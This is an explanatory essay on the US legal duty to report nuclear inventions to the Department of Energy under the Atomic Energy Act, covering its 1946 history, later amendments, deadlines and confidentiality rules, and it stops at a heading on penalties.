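# The duty to report nuclear inventions to the US government, and what an AI equivalent would require

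## Nuclear material, patents and the agency that receives the reports

United States law requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or using atomic energy to describe it to the federal government. Congress first imposed this duty in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. An inventor can meet the duty by sending a report to the Department of Energy (DOE) or by applying for a patent, in which case the United States Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) gives DOE access to the application. The duty applies even to inventors who have no government contract, funding or license. Legislators writing reporting rules for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, since private companies do most of the work and officials may not hear of it unless someone is required to tell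 them.

The Act creates the duty in one short sentence, and the duty's scope depends mostly on terms defined elsewhere in the Act.

### The terms of the Act

Natural uranium is almost entirely one form, or isotope, called uranium-238. Well under one percent is the lighter isotope uranium-235, whose atoms split readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium and uranium-233, which people make in reactors, have the same property. The Act calls these substances, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, "special nuclear material." In the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, *Definitions* lists what the term covers: plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235 (meaning that someone has raised that isotope's share), any other material that the responsible agency adds, and any material artificially enriched by these substances.

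The definition of special nuclear material sets no minimum level of enrichment, so it includes fuel for ordinary power stations, which is enriched far less than a weapon needs. The Act puts uranium and thorium as they come out of the ground, and ores that contain enough of them, in a separate class called source material.

"Atomic energy" means all forms of energy released in nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, or in "nuclear transformation", which is any change of one atomic nucleus into another. This includes fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Congress confirmed this in 2024, when it added a definition of "fusion machine" that describes fusion as a way of transforming atomic nuclei. "Atomic energy" also seems to include the heat that a radioactive substance gives off as it decays.

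Congress defined "produce" only for special nuclear material, and gave the word three senses:

- to manufacture, make, produce or refine the material;
- to separate it from other substances that contain it;
- to make or produce new special nuclear material.

Enrichment plants, chemical plants that recover plutonium from used reactor fuel, and reactors that turn uranium into plutonium therefore all engage in production. "Produce" has its ordinary meaning where the Act refers to producing atomic energy.

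"Utilization" has no definition of its own. The closest definition is for a "utilization facility", which is equipment that the responsible agency has found capable of making use of special nuclear material, or specially adapted for making use of atomic energy, on a scale that matters to national defense or public safety. A power reactor is the standard example. Utilization therefore means making use. Congress wrote "except an atomic weapon" into the definition, which implies that a weapon would otherwise count as something that utilizes nuclear material.

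The tests of scale and safety in the definition of a facility determine which equipment needs a license, but the rule on inventions does not include them. An invention can be useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material even if nobody has built anything with it.

An "atomic weapon" is any device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is use as, or development of, a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device. The definition excludes the means of carrying or propelling the device if it is a separable part, so a nuclear warhead is an atomic weapon but the missile carrying it is not. A reactor that drives a warship is not an atomic weapon either, because its principal purpose is propulsion.

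Under the Act, a "person" who might owe a report can be an individual, a company, a university, a state, a foreign government or any federal agency except the one that administers the statute. The Act defines more than thirty terms, but not "invention" or "discovery", so inventors have little help in deciding whether an idea, a calculation or a half-working device has become reportable.

### Restricted Data

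In most of the American secrecy system, information is open until an authorized official decides that it needs protection and marks it. Officials do this under a presidential order, which a later president can rewrite. Nuclear information follows a different rule, which Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, making and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

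That definition applies regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work or whether any official has seen the result. A scientist creates Restricted Data as soon as they work out something new about the production of plutonium, and lawyers often describe such information as "born secret". Under DOE's regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information within the definition is presumed classified until the director of DOE's Office of Classification has decided its status.

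Nuclear information is secret by default because the harm from a disclosure is hard to undo. A foreign government that has learned how to make weapons material cannot be made to forget it, and an official who hears of a discovery after its publication is too late to keep it secret. The director therefore considers, among other criteria, whether release would significantly help an adversary develop a nuclear weapon, help terrorists do so, or expose a weakness in American weapons.

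The director must also consider factors on the same list that weigh against classification, such as whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish, and whether publication would benefit public discussion, education or economic growth. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information. The presumption therefore determines how the information is treated while a decision is pending, but has much less weight in the decision itself.

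As a further safeguard for private work, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that people in the United States generate without a government contract, and the decision must be in writing. "Secret whoever produces it" fairly describes the statutory definition, but in practice the regulation leaves some doubt about a private inventor's position before the Secretary has ruled on the work.

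The government has also released a great deal of information over the decades. DOE now presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors, magnetic confinement fusion and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs, the critical steps and components of material production, and the special features of naval reactors are Restricted Data. The exemption for civilian power does not cover uranium enrichment technology.

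Since this release of information, the duty to report has covered far more than what is secret. A better fuel rod for a commercial reactor, for example, must be reported because it is useful in the utilization of special nuclear material, although its details are very probably unclassified. DOE can therefore expect many reports and patent applications that don't need to be kept secret.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the regulation to expire five years after the new rule's planned start on July 13, 2026, unless the Secretary extends it. DOE said it would withdraw the change if it drew significant adverse comments. Restricted Data would remain a legal category if the regulation expired, because the Act defines it.

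### What a patent application discloses

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, generally twenty years from filing. In return, the inventor has to teach the public how the invention works, so the main part of an application is a written description, usually with drawings. The description must be full and clear enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, and it must include the best way the inventor knows of doing so. The claims, which follow the description, are numbered sentences that define exactly what the inventor wants to own. The inventor also signs a declaration that the invention is his or her own.

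An examiner at the Patent Office then compares the claims with earlier patents and publications, and may reject or narrow them. The office keeps applications confidential at first but publishes most of them eighteen months after filing. It publishes every granted patent in full, so anyone in any country can read it.

For nuclear inventions, this bargain conflicts with secrecy. Patent law requires a description that a competent stranger could follow, which is what a foreign weapons program would most like to have for a sensitive process. An inventor cannot avoid the problem by writing vaguely, because a vague description does not qualify for a patent. The Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. For other sensitive inventions, the government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids the applicant to disclose the invention and withholds the patent for as long as the order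 lasts.

This full description also makes a patent application a valuable source of information for the government. A report under the Act must contain a "complete description" of the invention. A proper application already has one, so filing an application in time takes the place of a report. Applicants also have a commercial reason to describe their work well, since a poor description puts their rights at risk. An inventor who prefers to keep a process as a trade secret has no such reason. Of the Act's invention provisions, only the separate reporting requirement would bring that process to the government's notice, and it depends on the inventor knowing the law and choosing to obey it.

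### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the Department of Energy

The Act requires reports to be sent to "the Commission", which it still defines as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC has not existed since 1975, so finding the present recipient requires reading two more statutes.

The AEC was a civilian agency led by five commissioners. It took over the wartime bomb project's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947 and went on to make weapons, sponsor research, promote civilian nuclear power and license the companies that built reactors. By the early 1970s, critics had long objected that one agency should not both promote and regulate the same industry. Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and divided its work between two new agencies in January 1975.

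Congress transferred the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions", in the words of the U.S. Code, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons program, the laboratories and the research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Under the U.S. Code's *Abolition and transfers*, the head of ERDA received every AEC function that the 1974 law did not send elsewhere. Receiving descriptions of inventions is not licensing, so on the plain terms of the statute that job went to ERDA.

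In its report on the 1974 law, a Senate committee reached the same result provision by provision. Its analysis, which the Code reprints in a note, assigns subsections (c) (the inventor's report), (d) (the Patent Office's notice) and (e) (the confidentiality of both) of section 151 to ERDA alone. The committee also assigned ERDA alone the power to classify and declassify Restricted Data, so the agency that learned of an invention could also decide whether to keep it secret. Section 152, on the sworn statement that patent applicants make about the origin of an invention, applied to both successors. A committee's analysis is not law, but this one agrees with the enacted text.

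The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 created DOE and transferred all of ERDA's functions to the Secretary of Energy, effective October 1, 1977 (U.S. Code, *General transfers*). Through this transfer and the 1974 transfer from the AEC to ERDA, DOE now receives the reports under section 151. The USPTO's regulation on confidential applications, which its *Statements to DOE and NASA* (2013) reprints for patent examiners, also names DOE as the department to be notified of applications relating to atomic energy.

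Congress has amended the definitions many times since 1975 and in places has written "the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Secretary of Energy, as appropriate". It never made that change to the definition of "Commission" or to section 151. An inventor who reads the section alone could easily send a report to the NRC by mistake, because it is the only body with "Commission" in its name that still deals with nuclear matters.

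The table lists the three obligations that bring private inventions to DOE's attention. Sections 151 and 152 of the Act are codified at 42 U.S.C. 2181 and 2182.

| Obligation | Who owes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention report, section 151(c) | Anyone whose invention or discovery is useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, unless that person describes it in a patent application within the same period | DOE | Within 180 days after the person first discovers, or first has reason to believe, that the invention is useful in this way |
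| Patent Office referral, section 151(d) | The director of the Patent Office, for every application that in the director's opinion discloses a reportable invention | DOE, which also gets access to the application | The Act sets no deadline |
| Sworn statement, section 152 | The applicant for a patent on such an invention, unless DOE has already settled its own rights in it | The Patent Office, which forwards copies of the statement and the application to DOE | With the application, or within 30 days after the Patent Office asks for it |

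## The 1946 law: report within sixty days

The 180-day report that inventors owe today began in 1946 as a sixty-day report on a narrower set of inventions. Congress put it in section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the law that created the AEC. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill in December 1945 and the President approved it on August 1, 1946. Section 11 placed this security measure among rules on patents, which the wartime bomb project had relied on heavily.

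### Wartime patents and outside inventors

During the war, the government tried to own every invention that came out of the bomb project, which the army ran as the Manhattan District. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson said in a statement that everyone who worked on the project, in science or industry, had to assign their rights in such inventions to the government (discussed in Picker, 2014). Lawyers in the project's Patent Division enforced this by negotiating patent clauses in contracts and checking scientists' notebooks and research reports, according to the official history (Manhattan District, 1946). By the end of 1946, the division had recorded some 5,600 inventions and approved about 2,100 of them for patent applications, which it filed in secret.

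These methods did not cover people without a contract. The division could offer to buy an independent inventor's rights, but otherwise it depended on the Patent Office. A 1940 law allowed the Commissioner of Patents to issue secrecy orders. The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime research office, set up a program to censor nuclear patent applications after French physicists sought patents on the idea of a reactor.

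Robert Lavender, a retired navy captain who headed the Patent Division, testified before the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy in February 1946, while it was considering McMahon's bill. According to the Gisborne Herald's *Atomic Bomb Secret* (1946), he said several people, some of them foreigners, had applied for atomic energy patents before the United States began making the bomb.

*Patents and Atomic Energy*, a 1947 article by the lawyers James Newman and Byron Miller, gives a fuller account of Lavender's evidence. Newman had been counsel to the committee, and the article defends the patent section that came out of it. They report Lavender's assurance that the government had applications on file for every detail of the work, including the bomb itself, and that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes. McMahon could not see why anyone needed to patent the bomb. Lavender replied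 that he had known the first explosion would cause "a great deal of speculation" among scientists and engineers outside the project, and that many of them would file applications. When two applicants claim the same invention, the Patent Office holds a proceeding called an interference to decide between them, and the one who filed first has a great advantage. Lavender wanted to spare the government "the handicap of being the second one to file".

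Lavender feared losing ownership. He expected competent engineers to start working on the problem themselves once they knew a bomb was possible, and one of them might end up with rights the government needed. Patents could not restrain a hostile country, as Picker points out, so their value lay in settling who would control the field after the war. In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), Wellerstein calls the program an ad hoc attempt to legally control an essentially unregulated technology.

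Lavender did not satisfy McMahon or Senator Eugene Millikin. Newman and Miller joke that anyone who built a private atomic bomb would at least be liable to a civil suit. Wellerstein raised a more serious objection in a radio story carried by WVIA (2008), saying that the filings went against the project's own security rules, under which officials split up information and disguised it with code names.

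### Why Congress wanted reports

Congress settled ownership more simply. Section 11(a)(1) barred patents on any invention useful solely in producing fissionable material (now legally called special nuclear material) or in using it or atomic energy for a military weapon. It also revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. If an invention had other uses too, section 11(a)(2) let the patent stand but denied the patent holder any rights over those two uses. An outsider could therefore no longer gain patent rights over the government's weapons work by filing first.

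The ban also took away the usual reason for an inventor to describe an invention to the government, but private people could still invent. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* directed the AEC to ensure that private people and institutions continued nuclear research, and to supply them with fissionable material in amounts too small for a bomb. Researchers could also produce the material in their own facilities if the AEC judged that those facilities could not make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. The clause that prohibited private atomic weapons expressly left research on them lawful.

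Newman and Miller explain that in the fields where Congress had barred patents, inventors brought their work to the AEC instead of the Patent Office. They also give a practical reason for the change. The AEC owned all fissionable material and, apart from small research facilities, every plant that produced it, so it needed prompt and detailed news of outside developments to run its production and research programs. If a private laboratory found a cheaper way to separate uranium, the country would benefit only if the AEC heard about it.

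Secrecy was another reason for the reporting duty. Newman and Miller thought the 1940 power to keep patent applications secret had presumably lapsed for applications filed after the war. The new Act restricted the spread of nuclear information, but the AEC could hardly protect a discovery it did not know about.

### What section 11(a)(3) required

The reporting duty fell on "any person who has made or hereafter makes" a covered invention or discovery, so it included work finished before the law existed. Then, as now, the duty did not depend on a government contract or license.

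The duty covered inventions useful in producing fissionable material, or in using fissionable material or atomic energy for a military weapon. The 1946 definition of fissionable material matched today's definition of special nuclear material, except that it did not name uranium-233. An invention useful only for civilian purposes, such as Newman and Miller's example of a small reactor that propels a ship, fell outside the duty. Its inventor could still seek a patent, and the Patent Office had to notify the AEC of such applications. The boundary was not always clear. Reactors can turn uranium into plutonium, so an improvement intended for power might also be useful in producing fissionable material.

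"Useful" was a broad test. The patent ban in section 11(a)(1) applied only to inventions useful *solely* for the two purposes, but the reporting duty had no such limit. Newman and Miller point out that Congress used narrower terms elsewhere in the Act, such as "specially designed" and "peculiarly adapted". They were discussing section 11(a)(2), whose wording could cover a stepladder or a hammer if the AEC's plants used one, though they expected the AEC to apply it sensibly. The reporting duty was worded just as broadly. High-vacuum pumps, for instance, are used in isotope separation as well as in many industries, so the inventor of a better pump could owe a report.

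The report had to contain "a complete description" of the invention, a phrase Congress did not define. Section 11(a)(3) did not require the report to state who else knew of the invention, whether the inventor planned to publish it, or whether anyone was already using it. As today, a patent application filed in time took the place of a report. As worded, the section allowed this even for an invention that nobody could patent.

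The report was due on the latest of three dates:

- the sixtieth day after the Act became law, which was September 30, 1946;
- the sixtieth day after the inventor completed the invention;
- the sixtieth day after the inventor first discovered, or first had reason to believe, that the invention was useful for one of the covered purposes.

A chemist who finished a process for purifying plutonium in 1944, and knew what it was for, would have had until September 30, 1946 to report it. An engineer who completed a weapon component on March 1, 1947, and understood its use, would have had until April 30 of that year. If a metallurgist finished a corrosion-resistant coating on the same day in 1947 but learned only on June 1, 1949 that it would suit a uranium enrichment plant, the report would have been due on July 31, 1949.

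Because the latest date applied, inventors who saw a military use early still had until sixty days after completing the invention to report it. The section therefore did not require inventors to tell the AEC about unfinished work. Inventors who never had reason to see the connection with weapons or fissionable material did not have to report at all.

### Newman and Miller on enforcement

Newman and Miller defended section 11 against its critics, but they had doubts about enforcing its reporting duty. They called completion "unavoidably a vague concept" and predicted that the AEC would have to interpret it case by case. An invention may go through calculations, a laboratory test and a working plant, and the Act did not specify which of these stages counted as completion. Newman and Miller thought the main question should be whether the inventor had in good faith reported the invention as soon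 as there was reason to believe it workable and useful. This standard is sensible but stricter than the one Congress enacted, because a device may look workable months before it is complete, and an inventor who read the section literally could wait.

The law also allowed for inventors who did not know that their work mattered. Nuclear engineering was new, and security rules hid most of it, so someone who had never seen the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge could easily invent something the plants needed without realizing it. The third date in section 11(a)(3) gave these inventors sixty days from the time they had reason to know that their work mattered, but it did nothing to inform them. The AEC could not publish a detailed list of what it needed without revealing how its plants worked, and this secrecy made inventors less likely to know that they owed a report.

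Newman and Miller warned that a dishonest inventor could pretend that the invention was not yet complete, or claim not to know its importance to atomic energy. To disprove either claim, the AEC would first have to learn that the invention existed, then find evidence of how complete it was or what the inventor knew.

Newman and Miller expected the AEC's general powers to make enforcement much easier. Section 10(c) of the Act authorized it to require reports and records on nuclear research and to inspect that research. Where researchers produced fissionable material, the Act directed the AEC to require regular reports and to inspect frequently. The AEC could use these powers on private laboratories that had no government contracts. They would have been most useful against laboratories the AEC already knew about, such as those that obtained fissionable material from it. An unknown inventor with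 a new design on paper was much harder to find.

For this reason Newman and Miller thought that the AEC needed inventors to cooperate willingly. Some inventors were likely to be hostile, because opponents of the patent section had attacked it fiercely. A former assistant commissioner of patents had told a House committee that its drafters had copied it from the Soviet constitution. At one point the House had replaced the Senate's patent provisions with a version that did not provide for secrecy. Newman and Miller accused some opponents of deliberately spreading the idea that the law destroyed the patent system and took inventors' property without payment, and they urged the AEC to correct that idea.

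They believed that inventors would cooperate readily if the AEC handled reports about as efficiently as the Patent Office handled applications and paid for useful inventions under a fair and consistent policy. They admitted that deciding on awards would be among the AEC's hardest tasks. Their discussion of the reporting duty relies on inspection, persuasion and payment, and does not mention punishing inventors who stayed silent.

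### Reports and awards

Congress linked the report to payment. Section 11(e) created a Patent Compensation Board of at least two AEC employees to consider claims. Owners of patents that the Act revoked were entitled to just compensation. Inventors of covered devices who had no such right could apply for an award, but only if they had complied with the reporting requirement in section 11(a)(3), according to the scan of the Act released by the National Security Agency. An inventor who missed the deadline risked losing any claim to an award.

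Even an inventor who reported on time had no guarantee of payment, since the Act provided only that the AEC "may" grant an award. A dissatisfied inventor could go to the federal Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia, which had to accept the AEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

Newman and Miller thought that losing the right to a patent made little difference to most of these inventors. The inventor of a production device could not manufacture it without a license from the AEC, and could sell its use only to the government. On this view, an award was the main payment available, so inventors who wanted to be paid had good reason to report. The award was a weaker incentive for someone who wanted to keep a process secret for its profitable civilian uses.

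*Incentives & Awards*, a paper from around 1976 about the Board's work under the AEC and its successor, ERDA, reports that the Board had opened 38 cases in thirty years and decided 29. The median case took three years and four months, and one remained open for eighteen years. The paper compares these times favorably with those of patent cases in the federal courts, but they are far from the minimum of delay that Newman and Miller had wanted. Wellerstein describes a dispute over wartime patents on plutonium chemistry in which Glenn Seaborg's team waited about a decade before the AEC gave each inventor $100,000 in 1955.

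The 38 cases show that few people sought money through the Board. They included claims for compensation and royalties as well as awards, so they can't be used to count the inventors who filed reports. *Incentives & Awards* concludes that the Board had worked mostly as a substitute court and had played only an indirect part in giving inventors an incentive.

### Which worries later law answered

Congress removed the problem of defining completion. Since the changes of 1954 and 1961, the date of completion has not affected the deadline.

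Congress also made inventors less dependent on awards. The 1954 Act limited the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, so the inventor of a new enrichment process could again seek an ordinary patent. This probably did more to encourage disclosure than a faster Board could have, because it gave inventors a commercial reason to file that did not depend on the AEC.

As the government released more information, outside inventors could learn much more about which improvements would be useful and whether their own work mattered. By the mid-1970s, according to *Incentives & Awards*, classification had ended in all but a few areas of atomic energy. Inventors still had to guess in the areas that remained secret, including much of uranium enrichment.

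The changes did little about inventors who pretend not to know their invention's use. With the completion test gone, the deadline depends entirely on what the inventor knew or had reason to believe. The words "reason to believe" help the government somewhat, because it can argue that the facts available to the inventor made the use apparent, without proving what the inventor actually thought. But it can argue this only after learning of the invention some other way.

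## The duty as it stands today: section 151(c)

Congress has changed the reporting duty twice since 1946, in 1954 and 1961. After that, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lists only a renumbering in 1992 and a new title for the head of the Patent Office in 1999. The duty today therefore consists of two sentences that date from 1961.

Under section 151(c), anyone who "has made or hereafter makes" a covered invention or discovery must send DOE a complete description of it within 180 days of first discovering, or first having reason to believe, that it is useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy. No report is required if a patent application filed by the same deadline describes the invention or discovery.

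### A wider duty in 1954

The 1946 duty covered inventions for producing fissionable material or using it in weapons, but not purely civilian inventions. By 1954 the government wanted private industry to develop nuclear power. According to *Incentives & Awards*, President Eisenhower asked Congress in a message on February 17 of that year to lift the prohibitions on private use of atomic energy, loosen the restrictions on Restricted Data and allow more cooperation with other countries. By then Congress was less worried that private individuals would develop atomic weapons.

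In the same 1954 law, Congress widened the reporting duty to cover anything useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, for any purpose. For the first time, the inventor of a small reactor to propel a merchant ship, for example, had to report it. Congress probably expected private companies to make many more nuclear inventions once they could build reactors, and wanted the AEC to keep hearing about them.

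The 1954 law allowed ninety days to report an invention instead of sixty. The period still ran from the completion of the invention or the day the inventor realized its use, whichever was later. After the general clause, the law listed weapons separately in two clauses, one covering the use of special nuclear material in an atomic weapon and the other covering the use of atomic energy in an atomic weapon.

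The section's title no longer matches its contents. The table of contents of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) lists section 151 as "Military Utilization", so someone designing fuel for a civilian power station would have had little reason to look there for a duty to report.

### The AEC's reasons for the 1961 changes

The present wording came from the AEC. The agency discussed the Act's patent chapter at three days of hearings in April 1959, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Atomic energy patents* (1959). The Joint Committee, made up of senators and representatives, oversaw the AEC. In 1960 the AEC put its proposed amendments into a bill, but Congress adjourned before the committee could act on it. The AEC offered the same patent amendments again in 1961 and explained each one in a written statement, included in the Joint Committee's *AEC Omnibus Bills,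 1961, and Amendment to Section 170* (1961).

The AEC asked Congress to delete the two weapon clauses because they were "superfluous". The general clause already covered anything useful in using special nuclear material, including in a weapon. The ban on weapon patents in section 151(a) supports this reading, because it refers to "utilization" of nuclear material or atomic energy "in an atomic weapon" and so treats a weapon as one way of utilizing them. A person who designs a better bomb component in a private workshop therefore still owes a report, although someone who compares the 1954 and 1961 versions without the AEC's statement might conclude that Congress had released weapon designers from the duty.

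The AEC justified the longer deadline only by saying that 180 days was "a more reasonable period" than ninety. In its statement, it did not say how many reports had been late or give an example of an inventor who had run out of time. Drafting a patent application can take months, so the extra time probably helped inventors who planned to apply for a patent and would otherwise have had to write a separate report first. But it also meant that the AEC might learn of an important invention three months later than before.

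The AEC also called the completion date superfluous, on the view that the test of the inventor's knowledge already covered every situation the date covered. That is correct only if nobody can know that an invention is useful before finishing it. Under the 1954 wording, an engineer who understood from the start what her device was for had until ninety days after she completed it to report it. The AEC's argument works if an unfinished device is not yet an invention, but the AEC did not address that question in its statement.

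*Public Law 87-206*, approved on September 6, 1961, adopted the AEC's new wording for section 151 unchanged. It also replaced the section's title, "Military Utilization", which the AEC considered inadequate, with "Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports". The new title mentions reports but still gives the impression that the section concerns only weapons.

### Working out a deadline

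Suppose an engineer finishes a new seal for vacuum equipment in January 2027. On March 1 she realizes that it would be useful in uranium enrichment, which counts as producing special nuclear material. Under section 151(c), her 180 days start on March 2 and end on August 28, 2027. That is a Saturday, and the section makes no allowance for weekends, so she would be wise to send her report by Friday, August 27. The table compares her position under the three versions of the law.

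| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | Since 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions covered | Useful in producing fissionable material, or in using it or atomic energy for a military weapon | Useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy; weapons also named separately | The same as in 1954, without naming weapons |
| Time allowed | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Period runs from | The later of completion and realizing the use | The later of completion and realizing the use | Realizing the use, or having reason to |
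| Engineer's last day | April 30, 2027 | May 30, 2027 | August 28, 2027 |

The words "reason to believe" can make her deadline earlier. Suppose a customer told her on February 1 that enrichment plants had been looking for a seal like hers, and she thought no more about it until March. DOE could argue that she had reason to believe on February 1 that the seal was useful for enrichment, which would make her report due on July 31. Section 151(c) does not specify which date controls when an inventor has reason to believe something before actually discovering it, but the word "first" suggests the earlier one. If the later date controlled, an inventor could delay the deadline by declining to think about the evidence.

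The test also depends on the particular inventor, because the period starts when "such person" has reason to believe. An engineer who once worked at an enrichment plant would recognize that a new seal is useful in enrichment sooner than one who makes equipment for food factories, so her 180 days would begin earlier. A letter from DOE saying that a device would be useful in enrichment would presumably start the period for any inventor, but DOE would first have to know about the device.

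The deadline is less clear for unfinished work. Suppose instead that on March 1 the engineer has only a drawing of the seal but already knows it would be useful in enrichment, and that she finishes a working version on September 1. The 1954 law would have given her until November 30. Under the present law, her report is due on August 28 if the drawing counts as an invention that she "has made". If she makes the invention only when she finishes the working version, she has until February 28, 2028. Removing the completion date from the deadline thus made the due date uncertain for people who know early what they are building, in this case by six months.

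Section 152 of the Act gives some support to the later date. It covers inventions "made or conceived" during work under government contracts, while section 151(c) covers only inventions that a person has "made". Congress rewrote both sections in the same 1961 law, so the difference suggests that having an idea does not by itself create a duty to report. A cautious inventor would still count from the earlier date, because a patent application can describe a device that nobody has built, and an inventor who can write that application can also write a report.

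### Who must report, and which inventions

Section 151(c) requires a report only from the person who made the invention. An investor who hears about a new enrichment process, or a rival who buys the drawings, does not have to report it, even if they understand its importance. The government can therefore learn of an invention through this section only from the inventor, who often has the most to lose by disclosing it.

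In a company, it can be unclear who the maker is. The Act's definition of a "person" includes both the engineer who had the idea and the corporation that employs her. Section 151(c) contains no rule on whether a report from one satisfies the other's duty. It also excuses a person from reporting only if "such person" files the patent application. This wording caused little difficulty in 1961, when American inventors normally had to apply in their own names. Since 2012, a company that owns an invention has been able to apply in its own name. If it does, a strict reader could object that the engineer has filed nothing, although DOE would have the description it needs and little reason to complain.

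Section 151(c) has no geographical limit either. Read literally, "any person" includes a German engineer working in Germany. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so they would probably not apply the duty to her. It is less clear whether they would apply it to an American company's laboratory abroad.

The phrase "invention or discovery" is broad, and a discovery need not be a machine or a process. If a physicist finds that a particular color of laser light excites uranium-235 but not uranium-238, she may be unable to patent that fact about nature. But the fact would be very useful for separating the two isotopes, and the word "discovery" seems to cover it.

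The duty probably covers inventions the government already knows about. Section 155 of the 1954 Act prevents anyone from patenting something already known within the secret atomic energy program. In 1961 the AEC asked Congress to repeal that rule because the Patent Office was applying it so rigidly that it delayed the agency's own patents, but Congress left it in place. Section 155 refers to what the government already knows in secret as an "invention or discovery", the same words that section 151(c) uses. If the words mean the same thing in both sections, an outsider who independently works out a classified process must report it. DOE has good reason to want such reports, because they show that outsiders can now work out a secret on their own.

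"Useful in" is as low a standard as it was in 1946. A separation method that works in the laboratory but costs ten times as much as existing methods is still useful in producing special nuclear material. For ordinary industrial goods, the duty stays within reasonable limits mainly because it depends on what the inventor knows, and many people who make pumps and valves have never considered whether a nuclear plant could use them.

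Since 1954 the duty has been just as broad for peaceful uses. The inventor of a new battery powered by radioactive decay probably has to report it, and by the same deadline as the designer of a bomb component.

### What the report must contain

The Act requires only a "complete description." The inventor need not use a particular form, name a contact or say where the work took place. Section 151(c) does not direct DOE to acknowledge a report, evaluate it or reply by any date, so an inventor who reports and hears nothing back has done everything the section requires.

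A report can also omit when the inventor realized what the invention was for, although the deadline depends on that date. An inventor can therefore file a year late without admitting it, and DOE cannot tell from the description alone whether the report is on time. Allowing this omission makes it easier for people who learn of the duty late to comply, but it does little to help DOE identify those who held back deliberately.

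Section 151(c) does not stop an inventor from publishing a discovery before reporting it. An inventor could publish an account of a new reactor part on the first day and report it on the 180th. Other sections of the Act restrict the disclosure of Restricted Data, and the government can use the Invention Secrecy Act to stop a patent applicant from disclosing an invention, but neither law imposes a general ban on publishing during the 180 days. If an inventor publishes early, DOE may learn of a sensitive discovery from a journal at the same time as foreign governments do.

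Section 151(c) excuses an inventor from reporting an invention "described" in a patent application. The exemption does not repeat the word "complete", but this probably matters little because patent law requires a full description. The application must be filed with the United States Patent and Trademark Office, so one filed only in Europe does not count, and it must be filed within the 180 days. If the engineer with the vacuum seal applies for a patent in October 2027, she has missed the exemption and must still report to DOE, even though the Patent Office will probably refer her application there.

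The official Code's heading for subsection (c) could lead a reader to send the report to the wrong place. The heading describes a report to the director of the Patent Office, but the text requires the inventor to file "with the Commission". The 1961 law has no such heading. A report sent to the Patent Office without a patent application does not satisfy the duty.

### Confidentiality under section 151(e)

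Before 1961, inventors depended on the AEC's own practice to keep their reports private. The AEC told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a new subsection (e) would give "express statutory sanction" to that practice. The AEC based the wording closely on section 122 of the patent law, which governs how the Patent Office handles applications.

Subsection (e) requires DOE to keep confidential the reports it receives and the patent applications the Patent Office lets it see. DOE may not give out any information "concerning" them, not just the descriptions they contain. If a competitor asks whether a company has reported a new enrichment process, DOE should not answer, because even a yes would disclose a line of research.

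Confidentiality has three exceptions:

- the inventor or owner may authorize a disclosure;
- DOE may disclose what is necessary to carry out any Act of Congress;
- DOE may disclose information in "special circumstances", as it determines.

The exception for authorized disclosure applies if either the inventor or the owner authorizes it, so an inventor who has sold an invention could apparently release DOE from its duty of confidence without the buyer's agreement. A buyer would be wise to settle this in the contract.

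The exception for Acts of Congress extends beyond nuclear law. DOE could pass a report to prosecutors investigating a breach of the Atomic Energy Act, or to the Department of Defense if the two departments had to decide whether an invention needed protection under the Invention Secrecy Act. Disclosure must be "necessary" for such a purpose, so convenience would not justify it.

The exception for special circumstances is the least predictable. Subsection (e) lists no criteria, does not require DOE to warn the inventor beforehand and provides no way to appeal. A reactor emergency that a reported invention might help control would clearly qualify, but a DOE official could interpret the phrase much more broadly. Still, DOE has a practical reason for restraint, since companies would be less willing to file reports if they saw them disclosed.

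Subsection (e) restricts what DOE discloses from the reports but not how DOE itself uses them. Officials could read a report on a cheaper separation process and redirect the department's own research. This is hardly an abuse, since Congress wanted reports in 1946 partly so that the AEC could improve its plants. An inventor who wants payment for government use needs a patent or a successful claim for compensation or an award. *Incentives & Awards* notes that the 1954 Act left the Patent Compensation Board's power to hear such claims substantially unchanged. The 1961 law gave claimants six years to apply, starting when their right first arose.

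A report protects a secret process better than a patent application does, because publication of the application would end any trade secret in it. Subsection (e) sets no date after which DOE may publish a report. A company that plans to use a new process in secret can therefore meet its legal duty without revealing the process to competitors, provided it trusts DOE with the description.

In 1961, Congress kept accident reports from licensed nuclear companies out of evidence in damages suits, but the same law gave invention reports no similar protection.

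### Penalties

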